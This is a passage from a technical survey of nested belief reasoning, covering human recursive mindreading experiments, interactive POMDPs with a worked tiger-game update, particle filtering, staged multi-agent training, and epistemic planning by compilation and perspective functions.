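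Lee and Wilks report that Lee studied collections of recorded dialogues in 1994 and found no exchange that needed more than two levels of nested belief. Speakers made mistakes about their common ground but quickly repaired them with corrections and repetitions. Lee and Wilks don't say whether the two levels include the speaker's own beliefs, so the limit could be second- or third-order beliefs.

Taylor and Carletta found few cases in the recorded Map Task dialogues where somebody attached a name to the wrong landmark. Speakers usually caught these errors quickly because they expected new landmarks to be close to the current part of the route. When they caught an error late, they tended to discard everything they had agreed since the error and start again, instead of working out who had believed what.

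Dialogue systems of the period seldom supported deep nesting, and those that did appeared not to need it except in some situations involving deception. This is weaker evidence than the recordings, because designers may have left out deep nesting because it was slow or hard to program. The recordings show only that an observer can explain the conversations without deep nesting, not what the speakers were thinking. The speakers, who were discussing a swamp, also had little reason to deceive each other.

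### Secrecy and deception

Taylor and Carletta accept that agents need separate deep beliefs when one of them has a goal of secrecy or deception. Their example comes from Taylor's program CYNIC, which plans deceptive utterances. A spy, Sergei, truthfully tells Natasha that a secret weapon is in a certain city. She answers that he would say so only if he wanted her to think it was in a different city, and concludes that it is where he said.

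Sergei truthfully names the city where the weapon is, but he wants Natasha to take this as a lie and believe that the weapon is in the other city, G(Sergei, B(Natasha, other city)). He therefore wants her to think that he is trying to make her believe it is in the city he named, G(Sergei, B(Natasha, G(Sergei, B(Natasha, named city)))). Once Natasha has recognised both goals, she has a third-order attitude about the other city and a fifth-order attitude about the named city, so a single value for all deeply nested attitudes would be useless to her.

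The three types are enough to represent simpler deceptions. Ben's plan to keep Ann looking in the drawer needs only his own belief and hers. Ann's pretence of searching the drawer uses the third value, which is still defined at that point. The three types are no longer enough when Ben has noticed Ann at the window and then sees her rummaging. He knows that she knows where the key is, so he can't make sense of the rummaging unless he can also represent that she thinks he is fooled.

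Some deceptions are cooperative. A physics teacher may present Newton's mechanics as true while knowing about relativity. As long as the pupil suspects nothing, only the teacher's belief differs from the other two values. If the pupil becomes suspicious, the teacher can admit to the simplification, because she never had the goal of hiding it.

The harder problem is that a program may not know which kind of conversation it is in. If it assumes cooperation and then discovers that its partner has been lying, it may need distinctions it never stored between deeply nested beliefs. It can reconstruct them only if it has kept a record of who saw and heard what.

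### How deep people can go

A limit of three types would be questionable if people routinely reasoned at great depth, since they might have a reason to do so. Until 2015, most of the evidence on adults came from the Imposing Memory Task, which dates from 1998. Participants hear a story about several characters and answer questions about who thinks what about whom. They do well up to about the fourth level, or the fifth if researchers count the participant's own belief, and much worse after that. *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Valle, Massaro and colleagues, 2015) used this task and a new false-belief task with 110 adolescents and young adults, who did worse at levels three to five than at the first two.

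O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015), in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, argue that the task is badly designed. For example, 13 of the 50 questions about mental states that they examined joined several shallow statements into what looked like one deep chain. They wrote four new stories, filmed each one both with actors and with a narrator, and asked 66 students to choose which of two further scenes fitted each story. The students were right about 90% of the time, with little sign of a decline even at seven levels, although they became less confident. Jones, Trott and Bergen later replicated the result using both the original method and a stricter measure.

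In *Is recursive "mindreading" really an exception to limitations on recursive thinking?* (2023), Wilson, Hruby and colleagues suspected that participants were using shortcuts. Someone who starts at one end of a long chain and stops partway can still reach the right answer. For one nine-level question about a shopping trip, 14 of the 16 possible partial chains gave the same answer as the whole chain. Wilson and colleagues say similar problems affect more than half the questions in O'Grady and colleagues' study and another recent one.

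They therefore wrote stories in which the characters' beliefs differ much more. In one, a child's drawing moves from a box to a bush, under a car, and then through several rooms, while different members of the family miss different moves. In a five-level question, participants had to say where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is. They could reread the story. They chose from seven answers, so guessing would be right 14% of the time.

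| Five-level questions | Correct |
|---|---|
| Older stories | 80% |
| New stories, first experiment | 17% |
| New stories, second experiment | 15% |
| New stories, with a large bonus and help | 45% |

The help was encouragement to take time and use pen and paper, and simpler questions that built up to the difficult one. Even with this help, a majority of participants answered both stories correctly only at the first two levels. The new stories have more characters and one is much longer, so the extra memory load may account for some of the drop from 80%. But two of the eight partial chains still lead to the right answer in the new stories, which would overstate people's ability.

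The two sets of results may reflect different abilities. O'Grady and colleagues asked viewers, for instance, whether Stephen knows that Elaine knows how Bernard feels about her. They argue that viewers have to process the whole chain to answer. But a viewer who remembered that Stephen was present at the right moment might answer correctly without working through the chain. Wilson and colleagues call this kind of shortcut "dodging" and suggest that it may often be good enough in everyday life. It fails when almost everyone in the chain believes something different, as in the story about the drawing.

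The case for limiting depth in cooperative dialogue holds whichever side is right. If people can easily follow seven levels, Lee's speakers stayed within two because they had no use for more. If people struggle beyond two, they manage to cooperate without the ability. Human limits matter more for an agent that might be facing a liar, because the depth it needs depends on how deeply the liar can reason. If Wilson and colleagues are right, few people could plan a deception five levels deep mid-conversation, but that limit would not protect the agent against another program.

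## Nested beliefs as probabilities

Suppose Ben has just put the key on the shelf when he hears a noise at the window. He can move the key again or leave it there and risk losing it. If he assigns a utility of −1 to the nuisance of moving the key and −10 to losing it, he should move it whenever the probability that Ann will come and take it is above 0.1. A possible-worlds model includes a world where she saw him and a world where she didn't, but it doesn't assign them probabilities, so he can't use it to decide whether to move the key.

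Ann's beliefs also come in degrees. If she only glimpsed Ben's hand near the shelf, she might be 60% sure that the key is there, and she might not look unless she is 90% sure. To predict what she will do, Ben needs to assign a probability to each degree of confidence she might have. Together, these probabilities form a probability distribution over her beliefs.

Planning programs often represent uncertainty with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent can't see the state of the world directly, so it gives each possible state a probability. Its actions change the state with known probabilities, and how likely each observation is depends on the state. After each action and observation, the agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward.

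An ordinary POMDP does not represent other agents, so a designer has to treat their actions as random noise. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) describe two drawbacks of this approach in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. Old observations become less useful, because the noise may have changed the world since they were made. The agent also never gets better at predicting the other agent, because the noise has fixed probabilities.

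### Types and recursive models

The economist John Harsanyi faced a similar problem in the 1960s, in games where players don't know each other's payoffs. A player's choice then depends on her beliefs about the others' payoffs, her beliefs about their beliefs, and so on. Harsanyi combined all the private information that bears on a player's decision into her type. Albrecht and Stone explain that he avoided the infinite regress by assuming that the types come from a probability distribution that is common knowledge. They call this assumption impractical for an agent that deals with strangers, because the strangers haven't been given a shared distribution.

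In the Recursive Modeling Method, which Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee developed in the 1990s, an agent assigns its own probabilities to several models of the other agent, so no shared distribution is needed. The models can differ in the payoffs and depth of reasoning they attribute to the other agent. The agent predicts an action from each model and weights the predictions by the models' probabilities. Each prediction may require predicting the agent's own action from the other's point of view, so the method stops at a chosen depth and makes a simple assumption there, such as that every action is equally likely.

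### Interactive POMDPs

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi extended this method to agents that act many times and learn as they go. In their interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, each state that Ben considers has two parts, a physical state and a model of Ann. There are two kinds of model:

- An intentional model is a type. It consists of Ann's beliefs and what they call her frame, which covers the actions open to her, what she can observe, how she thinks the world works, and her rewards. The model assumes that she chooses the best action given all this.
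- A subintentional model predicts her actions without ascribing beliefs or preferences to her. Fictitious play is an example, since it uses only the frequencies of her past moves.

Ben can't observe Ann's model or change it directly. He can influence what she believes only by changing something she might observe.

The models are built up in levels. An agent with a level-0 belief assigns probabilities only to physical states and treats all other agents as noise. A level-1 belief assigns probabilities to combinations of physical states and level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 belief does the same with models up to level 1, and so on. A belief's strategy level is therefore one less than its order. Ann's third-order belief in the key story, which lets her pretend to search the drawer, requires level 2.

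Let *a* be Ann's action and *b* Ben's. Let *o*ᴬ and *o*ᴮ be what each of them then observes, *s* the physical state and *m* Ben's model of Ann. Ben's new probability for a state *s*′ and a model *m*′ is

P′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ P(s, m) × P(a | m) × P(s′ | s, a, b) × P(oᴮ | s′, a, b) × P(oᴬ | s′, a, b)

The sum covers all the earlier states and models, all of Ann's possible actions, and all the observations that would turn her old model *m* into the new one *m*′. In words, Ben does the following:

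1. For each model of Ann, he solves her decision problem to find out what she would do. If several actions are equally good, he gives them equal probabilities.
2. He works out how her action and his own would change the physical state.
3. For each observation she might have received, he updates her beliefs as she would.
4. He weights each result by how likely she was to make that observation, and how likely he was to make the one he actually made.

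Bayesian inverse planning also uses a planner to infer beliefs from actions. In an I-POMDP, though, Ben may not see Ann's action and may have to infer it from its effects. He also has to keep track of what she learns while he is watching.

### One update in the tiger game

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the update with a game. Ben and Ann face the same two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. On each turn, a player can open a door or listen. The payoffs are 10 for finding the prize, -100 for meeting the tiger and -1 for listening. A player who listens hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time. The listener also usually hears a creak if the other player opens a door, and hears no creak 90% of the time if both listen. If either player opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side for the next turn.

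Suppose Ben has no idea where the tiger is, and knows that Ann has no idea either. He listens and hears a growl from the left but no creak.

Ben first solves Ann's problem. At 50% she is too unsure to open a door, so she listens. A growl from the left then raises her probability that the tiger is on the left to 0.85, and a growl from the right lowers it to 0.15. The tiger's two possible positions and Ann's two possible beliefs give four combinations. The predicted probabilities are Ben's before he takes his own observation into account. The likelihood is the probability of that observation, a growl from the left and no creak, which is 0.85 × 0.9 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 × 0.9 if it is on the right.

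| Tiger | Ann's probability for left | Predicted | Likelihood | Product | Ben's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.765 | 0.325 | 0.72 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.765 | 0.057 | 0.13 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.135 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.135 | 0.057 | 0.13 |

Adding the first two rows gives a probability of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, the same as if Ben had been alone. Adding the first and third rows gives a probability of about 0.75 that Ann also thinks it is probably on the left. The growl Ben heard is evidence about Ann's beliefs because the growl she heard depends on the same tiger.

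The second number becomes useful a turn later. Suppose both players listen again, and Ben again hears a growl from the left and no creak. With one move left, opening a door is worthwhile only if the probability that the tiger is behind the other one is above 0.9. Ann will be that sure if she has heard two growls from the same side. Continuing the calculation, Ben gives a probability of 0.70 that she will open the right-hand door, 0.04 that she will open the left-hand one, and 0.26 that she will listen. If Ben instead treats her as noise, these probabilities stay at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 whatever he hears.

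Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared the expected rewards of the two approaches. With only one turn to play, the rewards are equal, because nothing Ben learns about Ann can help him. With two turns, the I-POMDP does better because Ben can account for Ann behaving differently on the last turn. With three, he also gains from tracking her beliefs, and he can make better use of creaks. After a creak, he should discount the growls he heard before it, because Ann has probably opened a door and reset the tiger.

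### Why the recursion stops at level 0

To predict a level-1 Ann, a level-2 Ben has to solve her decision problem, which requires her prediction of a level-0 Ben. A level-0 agent doesn't model anyone, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP, and the recursion ends there. If Ben considers up to M models at each level, solving a level-l problem is equivalent to solving on the order of Mˡ POMDPs, so ten models at each of three levels would mean about a thousand. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) calls this complexity the main limitation of such models. Solving even one POMDP is PSPACE-hard with a finite number of turns and undecidable with an infinite number.

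Stopping at level 0 also means that an agent can't correctly model any agent at its own level or above. If Ben and Ann are both at level 1, each wrongly takes the other for a level-0 agent that treats other agents as noise. If both move up to level 2, each wrongly takes the other for a level-1 agent. Ben can't avoid this mistake by adding a model of Ann at his own level, because solving her problem would require solving his, which would require solving hers. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, where self-reference also makes a complete solution impossible.

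A more sophisticated opponent can exploit this. In the key story, a level-1 Ben has only level-0 models of Ann, and a level-0 Ann has no reason to pretend because she doesn't model his beliefs. So when the real Ann rummages in the drawer to fool him, he raises the probability that she thinks the key is there, and applying Bayes' rule more accurately only makes him easier to fool.

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence that doesn't require deeper reasoning. The agent checks whether its opponent's behaviour fits any of the models it holds. If none fits, it stops relying on them and switches to a defensive policy, such as leaving the game even if it ends up worse off. For example, a level-0 Ann who found the drawer empty would look elsewhere, so if Ann keeps rummaging for ten minutes,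 Ben can tell that something is wrong without knowing what.

Alon and colleagues tested this in a repeated bargaining game and a zero-sum game, where it led to fairer outcomes and less exploitation. An opponent that reasons through more levels of nested belief can still model the alarm and try to avoid triggering it, but doing so limits how much it can exploit the agent. An alarm that is too sensitive will make the agent suspect honest partners who behave oddly.

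### Beliefs that a program can't represent in full

In the tiger game, a level-0 belief is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. Ben's level-1 belief has to cover every value Ann's number might have, so it is generally a pair of curves, one for each position of the tiger. A level-2 belief has to give a probability to every pair of curves that could be the other player's level-1 belief.

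These curves can have any shape, and describing one can take arbitrarily many numbers. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009) use this in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* to show that beliefs at level 2 and above are, in general, only partial functions. A program that computes such a belief will therefore fail to assign a probability to some of the lower-level beliefs that the other agent could have.

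A designer can avoid the problem by allowing only curves described by a limited number of parameters. The problem never arises in some cases, such as when Ben knows that Ann started at exactly 0.5. She can then reach only a few beliefs after a few growls, and he can list them as in the table. The result matters more when an agent meets somebody whose beliefs it knows nothing about.

### Estimating beliefs with samples

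Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's own solution is to represent a belief by a set of samples, called particles. If 850 of Ben's 1,000 particles have the tiger on the left, his probability for the left is 0.85. Each particle also contains a model of Ann, and at level 2 her belief in that model is itself a set of particles. Their interactive particle filter updates the set as follows:

1. For each particle, it solves Ann's decision problem approximately and picks one of her best actions.
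2. It picks a new physical state at random, according to the probabilities of the possible results.
3. It makes a copy of the particle for each observation Ann might have received, and updates her belief in each copy. If her belief is a set of particles, the filter calls itself to do this.
4. It weights each copy by the probability of her observation and of Ben's.
5. It draws a new set of the original size, in which copies with high weights appear more often.

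The estimates come closer to the exact belief as the number of particles grows, but the filter needs considerably more particles at level 2 for the same accuracy. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz compared the filter's running time with that of a method that covers all the possible beliefs with a regular grid. These are the average times for one update in the tiger game, on a computer from the early 2000s.

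| Level | Particles or grid points | Particle filter | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.15 s | 22 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.33 s | 1 min 25 s |
| 2 | 500 | 2 min 23 s | 34 min 40 s |
| 2 | 1,000 | 11 min 41 s | 77 min |

The filter is much faster than the grid, but going from level 1 to level 2 multiplies its running time by about 1,000 with 500 particles and by about 2,000 with 1,000 particles. A modern computer would shorten all these times, but the pattern would remain because the total number of particles grows exponentially with the level. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz suggest using fewer particles at deeper levels, arguing that deeply nested beliefs are less likely to affect the best decision.

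They also measured how much reward the approximation loses. At level 1 of the tiger game, with two turns to play, the largest loss they observed was 5.61 with 100 particles and zero with 1,000. With three turns, the largest losses were 4.39 with 100 particles and 2.76 with 1,000. The upper limits they proved were far higher, such as 41.53 for 1,000 particles and two turns, and they couldn't derive a useful limit for level 2 and above. At those levels, a slightly wrong estimate of Ann's belief can make the program predict the wrong action, which might lead Ben to make his worst possible choice.

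The computation needed also grows with the number of turns planned ahead. A player in the tiger game has three actions and six possible observations, so each extra turn multiplies the number of beliefs to consider by 18. By the fifth turn there are over 100,000. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz reduced this number by considering only a random sample of the observations at each turn.

| Turns planned, at level 1 | All observations | Sampled observations |
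|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 s | 0.9 s |
| 3 | 1 min 44 s | 15 s |
| 4 | 19 min 17 s | 2 min 53 s |
| 5 | Out of memory | 4 min 13 s |
| 7 | Out of memory | 11 min 52 s |

Sampling helped much less in a larger problem, where a drone searches nine areas for a target that tries to avoid it. That problem has only three possible observations, so a sample usually includes most of them. Planning four turns took two hours.

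### Goals as rewards

I-POMDPs represent an agent's goals only through the reward function in its frame, which specifies how good each outcome is for that agent. The drone's goal of finding its target is a reward for entering the area where the target is. If Ben isn't sure whether Ann wants the key or a pen, he can consider two frames for her with different rewards, and her actions will make one of them more probable.

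Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also allow rewards to depend on the other agent's model, but say that usually only the physical state matters. Ben's goal G(Ben, B(Ann, drawer)) could therefore be a reward for every state in which Ann is confident that the key is in the drawer. Ben may not need this reward, because if he is rewarded for keeping the key and can predict that a misinformed Ann will look in the wrong place, he will choose to mislead her.

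The update changes Ann's beliefs but never her frame. Ben can discover that she wanted the pen all along, but he can't represent her losing interest in the key halfway across the room. He can still represent her giving up because somebody has handed her a spare, since a reward for having any working key already explains that.

I-POMDPs have no direct counterpart to intention in Cohen and Levesque's sense, a goal with conditions on giving it up. At every step, an I-POMDP agent chooses the best action given its current beliefs, and it keeps no record of what it decided earlier. Suppose there are two equally good ways to reach the shelf, and Ann decided this morning to go round the left side of the table. Ben's model gives each route a probability of 0.5, because both are optimal and the model doesn't represent her decision. Once she has set off to the left, the model will correctly predict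 that she will continue that way, but only because going back would now take longer.

A designer could add such a trace with a subintentional model that has a memory, such as a finite-state controller that stores the next step of a plan. That model could predict that Ann will stick to her route. But it ascribes no beliefs or preferences to her, so it can't use them to work out when she would change her mind.

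### Cheaper approximations

Some methods save computation by simplifying what the other agent knows. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) replaces the other agent's problem with a nested Markov decision process, in which agents choose their actions according to the actual state. Computation then grows linearly with the nesting level instead of exponentially. In the key story, such a model can represent what Ann expects Ben to do, but it can't give her a false belief about the key, so she always goes to the shelf.

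*Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) trains neural networks in advance to suggest likely particles at each level, so the program doesn't have to search for them from scratch. More recently, Zhang and colleagues' AutoToM, which uses a language model to supply the possibilities for inverse planning, has adopted the same nested structure for higher-order questions. Its interactive state contains the physical state and the other agent's goal and lower-level belief. Because the language model estimates the probabilities, nobody has to write out the transition and reward functions first.

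Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, build the levels into the training of an agent and leave out the explicit beliefs. Their agents play a cooking game in which two partners must settle on one of three recipes without talking. Training has three stages:

1. The researchers supply level-0 agents, each with fixed behaviour.
2. They train level-1 agents to adapt to the level-0 agents.
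3. They freeze the level-1 agents and train a level-2 agent to work with them.

The level-1 agents learned to wait and see which recipe their partner chose. The level-2 agent learned that its partners would wait, so it usually committed first, and they followed.

The level-2 agent succeeded 82% of the time with adaptive partners it hadn't met before, compared with 63% for the same design trained only with level-0 partners. Five other designs also improved, from 35–56% to 68–92%, so the order of training seems to matter more than the details of the agent. When agents instead trained together at the same time, they succeeded every time with their training partners but only 19% of the time with others, apparently because they had developed private signals. In a study with 25 people, the level-2 agent completed 80% of the dishes, compared with 52% for an earlier method.

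These results are good evidence that training in levels helps an agent cooperate, but weaker evidence that the agent represents nested beliefs. The agent summarises its experience of a partner in a list of learned numbers, and a designer can't directly tell from those numbers what the agent thinks the partner believes. The task also doesn't require the agent to track a false belief like Ann's.

### When the level-0 model is wrong

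Every higher-level prediction depends on the level-0 model, which is the crudest in the hierarchy. It relies on assumptions about how frequently other agents act and what they do, often without much evidence.

The tiger game shows how much this can matter. A level-0 Ann treats Ben as noise, and the calculation for the second turn assumed that she expects this noise to open a door 20% of the time. After two growls from the left, she is about 95% sure that the tiger is there, so she opens the right-hand door. Suppose Ben instead assumes that she expects a door to open 80% of the time. She then thinks the tiger is more likely to have moved between the growls, so two growls make her only 88% sure. That is below the threshold of 0.9, so she listens again. Ben's probability that she will open the right-hand door falls from 0.70 to zero, although only his assumption about what she expects of him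 has changed. A level-2 agent who models Ben would repeat the mistake and plan for a Ben who doesn't expect any door to open.

One remedy is to include several level-0 models. If Ann does open the door, Ben can then shift probability towards the models that predicted it. This works only if at least one of them is roughly right, and each extra model adds computation at every level above. Another remedy is to fit the model to data. Albrecht and Stone describe work by Camerer and colleagues, who used records of people playing games to estimate what share of players reasons at each level. An agent can then assign probabilities to several levels of opponent instead of assuming that everybody is exactly one level below it. But such estimates may not apply to a new game, or to players who aren't human.

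*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) examined how chains of this kind go wrong in language models. The models had to write out the best response at each level, for example 70 for a level-0 opponent, then 68, then 66. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that had trouble reaching the right depth, took the wrong number of steps rather than making a mistake at one level and carrying it through the rest of the chain.

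An error in the starting point still carries through to every level, even if each step is right. If each player undercuts the one below by two, a chain that starts from 80 instead of 70 will be ten too high at every level. Biswas and colleagues use the same inheritance to keep private signals out. They prove that, under certain conditions, their agents won't develop such signals at any level. One of the conditions is that someone has designed the level-0 agents by hand without them.

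## Nested beliefs in planning programs

Epistemic planning searches for a sequence of actions that will leave the agents with particular knowledge or beliefs, such as "Ben knows the secret, and does not know that Ann knows it". Unlike an I-POMDP, which predicts what another agent will probably do, it does not use probabilities and usually does not predict other agents' actions.

Suppose Carol wants Ann and Ben to learn a secret without Ben knowing that Ann knows it. Carol and Ann are in one room, Ben is in another, and everyone in a room hears whatever anyone says there. Carol can reach her goal by telling Ann the secret, then walking to the other room and telling Ben. If she told them together, both would still learn the secret, but Ben would know that Ann knew it. A planner that tracked only who knew the secret could not distinguish these plans. This is a small case of Grapevine, a standard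 test problem in which each agent has a secret and can share it with everyone in the same room.

### Why the search may never end

In *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, Bolander and Andersen (2011) named epistemic planning and defined it in dynamic epistemic logic. Each state in the search is a Kripke model, and each action is an event model that turns one Kripke model into another. The planner tries every action from the starting state, then every action from each result, until it finds a state where the goal is true.

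Bolander and Andersen's planner can also prepare for things an agent will find out later. If Ann doesn't know whether the key is in the drawer, she can plan to open it and then act on what she finds. To allow this, the planner represents uncertainty that will be resolved during the plan differently from uncertainty that will remain.

Ordinary planning problems have a finite number of states, so a search eventually finds a plan or runs out of states. The number of possible Kripke models is unlimited, because private events can keep adding worlds. Bolander and Andersen prove that whether a plan exists is decidable for one agent but only semi-decidable for several. With several agents, a search will eventually find a plan if one exists, but it may go on forever if none does, and no program can detect this in every case.

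*An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) shows that the problem of whether a plan exists stays undecidable for two or more agents even if no action changes a physical fact and no precondition contains a nested attitude. The proof uses a puzzle in which each block has one string of 0s and 1s on its top half and another on its bottom half. The task is to line up blocks, with repeats allowed, so that both rows read the same. For example, a block with 1 above 10, followed by a block with 01 above 1, gives 101 in both rows. No program can decide for every set of blocks whether this is possible.

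Achilleos turns any set of blocks into a planning problem. In the first part of a plan, each action adds a block by lengthening two chains of worlds, one for each row. In the second part, each action removes the same symbol from the end of both chains. The plan succeeds if it removes every symbol, so a planner that could always decide whether a successful plan exists could also solve the puzzle.

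The problem becomes decidable if all preconditions and effects concern only physical facts. Ben's move in the key story meets this condition if he can make it whenever he is in the room and the key is in the drawer. It does not meet the condition if he moves the key only when he believes Ann is away, because that belief is then a precondition.

Another option is to limit the depth of the beliefs that the planner distinguishes. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024) merges worlds that agree on the facts and on beliefs up to a chosen depth. The merging gives equivalent states an identical form, so the planner can easily recognise a state it has already reached. With finitely many facts and agents, only finitely many states differ up to that depth. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) uses neural networks that take graphs as input to guide the search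 through Kripke models. Good guidance can shorten the search, but it doesn't change whether the planning problem is decidable.

### Listing nested beliefs as facts

In *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*, Muise, Belle and colleagues (2021) translate the problem into an ordinary planning problem, a method known as compilation, instead of using Kripke models. Their program plans from one agent's point of view. It allows only nested beliefs made of a chain of steps such as "Ann believes" or "Ann considers possible", ending in a physical fact or its negation. The chains have a maximum length and can't contain "or", so there are finitely many, and the program makes each one a separate yes-or-no fact. An ordinary planner can then treat "Ann believes the key is in the drawer" the same way as "the door is open".

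Suppose Ben has noticed Ann at the window and wants her to believe again that the key is in the drawer. He can tell her he has put it back, and he expects her to believe him. With one physical fact and one level of belief for Ann, his list has six entries.

| Entry in Ben's list | Before he speaks | After |
|---|---|---|
| The key is in the drawer | No | No |
| The key is not in the drawer | Yes | Yes |
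| Ann believes it is in the drawer | No | Yes |
| Ann believes it is not in the drawer | Yes | No |
| Ann considers it possible that it is in the drawer | No | Yes |
| Ann considers it possible that it is not in the drawer | Yes | No |

The designer only has to specify the change in the third row. The compiler adds the other three changes to the action by applying two rules:

- If an action adds a belief, it also adds everything that follows from it. Ann considers possible whatever she believes, so the fifth entry becomes true.
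- If an action adds an entry, it deletes the opposite entry. The third entry is the opposite of the sixth, and the fifth is the opposite of the fourth.

Two further rules deal with deletion and doubt:

- If an action deletes an entry, it also deletes anything that implies that entry. If Ben stops thinking that Ann considers the drawer possible, he must also stop thinking that she believes the key is there.
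- If an effect has a condition and Ben isn't sure whether the condition holds, he gives up the opposite of the effect. Suppose Ann will believe him only if she trusts him, and he doesn't know whether she does. He can't conclude that she now believes the key is in the drawer, but he must stop being sure that she doesn't.

The compiler can apply these rules to one entry at a time before planning starts. This works because, without "or", two consistent entries never jointly imply an entry that neither implies alone. During the search, the planner can then check a nested belief by looking it up.

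The drawback is the length of the list. Each extra link can name any of the *n* agents and can be either "believes" or "considers possible", so it multiplies the number of chains by 2*n*. For one physical fact and its negation, with up to *d* links, the number of entries is

2 × (1 + 2n + (2n)² + … + (2n)ᵈ)

This gives six entries for one agent and one link, 518 for three agents and three links, and 18,662 for three agents and five links. (Every entry is already a belief of the planning agent, so a chain of *d* links represents a belief of order *d* + 1.)

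Researchers still use compilation when the beliefs are shallow. Shvo and colleagues' work on misconceptions about plans builds on Muise and colleagues' encoding. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents in simulated physical environments, uses compilation to check that its tasks can be solved. In one task, an agent must come to know that its partner knows a bowl is on a table. The compiler creates a fact for what each agent knows about the bowl and another for what the first agent knows about its partner's knowledge. It also adds actions for acquiring this knowledge, such as observing the bowl. An ordinary planner then searches for a plan.

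### Working out what agents see

Most entries in a compiled list never affect the plan. Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2019), in *What you get is what you see*, avoid creating them by working out what an agent knows from what it can see, and only when the search needs that information.

In this method, a state is a list of variables with values, such as the key's location and each agent's position. Each agent has a perspective function, which takes a state and returns the part the agent sees. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true and the agent sees the variables it depends on. "Seeing" includes other ways of finding out, such as hearing a message over the telephone.

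To check whether Ann sees that Ben sees the key, the program first applies Ann's function to the state, which leaves only what she sees. It then applies Ben's function to this partial state. If the result contains the key, the answer is yes. If Ann can't see Ben, his position is missing from her part of the state, so his function lacks the input it needs. For each extra agent in the question, the program applies one more function.

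The planner leaves reasoning about knowledge to an outside program. When the planner reaches a formula about knowledge in a precondition or goal, it calls this program, which applies the functions and returns an answer. Nesting is on demand, since the program builds only the nested perspectives that a precondition or goal mentions.

The method also makes it easy to check common knowledge, the knowledge counterpart of mutual belief. The program keeps only the variables that every agent sees, applies all the functions again to those variables, and repeats this until no more are removed. Every round except the last removes at least one variable, so a state with 20 variables needs at most about 20 rounds.

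Hu and colleagues give an example with two cameras. The first camera turns away from the second, and both can now see the first camera and an object beyond it. The set of things they both see leaves out the second camera, because the first can't see it. In the next round, the program therefore lacks the position it needs to work out the second camera's view, and the set becomes empty. The cameras have no common knowledge of the object, even though both see it.

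### Remembering what was last seen

The 2019 method represents knowledge but not false belief. In the version of the key story without the window, Ann doesn't see the key after she leaves, so the program can conclude only that she doesn't know where it is. To predict that she will go to the drawer, a program has to represent her belief that the key is still there. Bolander and Andersen's logic has the same limitation. In their version of the Sally-Anne task, Sally ends up not knowing where the marble is, whereas in the usual version she is sure that it hasn't moved.

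In 2023, Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky added beliefs of this kind in *Planning with Multi-agent Belief Using Justified Perspectives*. In their model, agents go on believing what they last saw until they see otherwise. The program now keeps the whole sequence of states in a plan. An observation function returns what an agent sees in each state, as the perspective function did before. The program gives anything out of view the value it had when the agent last saw it. The result is a justified perspective, the sequence of states as the agent believes it to have been.

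A nested perspective can have gaps. Suppose Ben watches Ann look at a coin in a box before he has seen the coin. She steps back, he looks in and sees heads, and the coin then flips to tails in front of him. To work out what Ben thinks Ann believes, the program needs a value for the coin at the moment she looked, but Ben had not seen one. It therefore searches backwards for an earlier value that he saw, finds none, and then searches forwards to the first value he saw afterwards. The program's answer is that Ben believes Ann believes the coin shows heads. This is a reasonable guess, but the coin could have flipped between her look and his. Hu and colleagues accept that no retrieval rule is right in every case.

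### The key story in perspectives

To apply the method to the key story, a modeller could supply these observation rules:

- Ben always sees where the key is and whether Ann is in the room, but never sees whether she is at the window.
- Ann always sees where she is herself. She sees where the key is if she is in the room or at the window.

If a perspective has no information about whether Ann is at the window, the second rule treats her as not there. The table gives the key's location in each perspective.

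| Event | Ann's perspective | Ben's perspective | Ann's perspective within Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann puts the key in the drawer | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| Ann leaves the room | Drawer, from memory | Drawer | Drawer, from memory |
| Ann looks in through the window | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer, from memory |
| Ben moves the key | Shelf | Shelf | Drawer, from memory |

The program fills in the last column by applying Ann's function to Ben's perspective. Ben has seen the key throughout but never saw Ann at the window. As far as he knows, she last saw the key when she was in the room, so he believes that she believes it is in the drawer.

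For Ann's third-order belief, the program applies Ann's function, then Ben's, then Ann's again. Ann has seen everything relevant, so the first step changes nothing, and the other two steps repeat the calculation for the last column. Ann correctly believes that Ben believes she thinks the key is in the drawer. The same procedure gives the right answer for every row of the original table of beliefs.

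With default ascription, Ann got this wrong unless something led her to record an exception about Ben. The perspective functions derive that exception from the ordinary assumptions that people believe what they see and go on believing it. The modeller specifies only who can see what and doesn't have to write down any nested beliefs.

### Values that change out of sight

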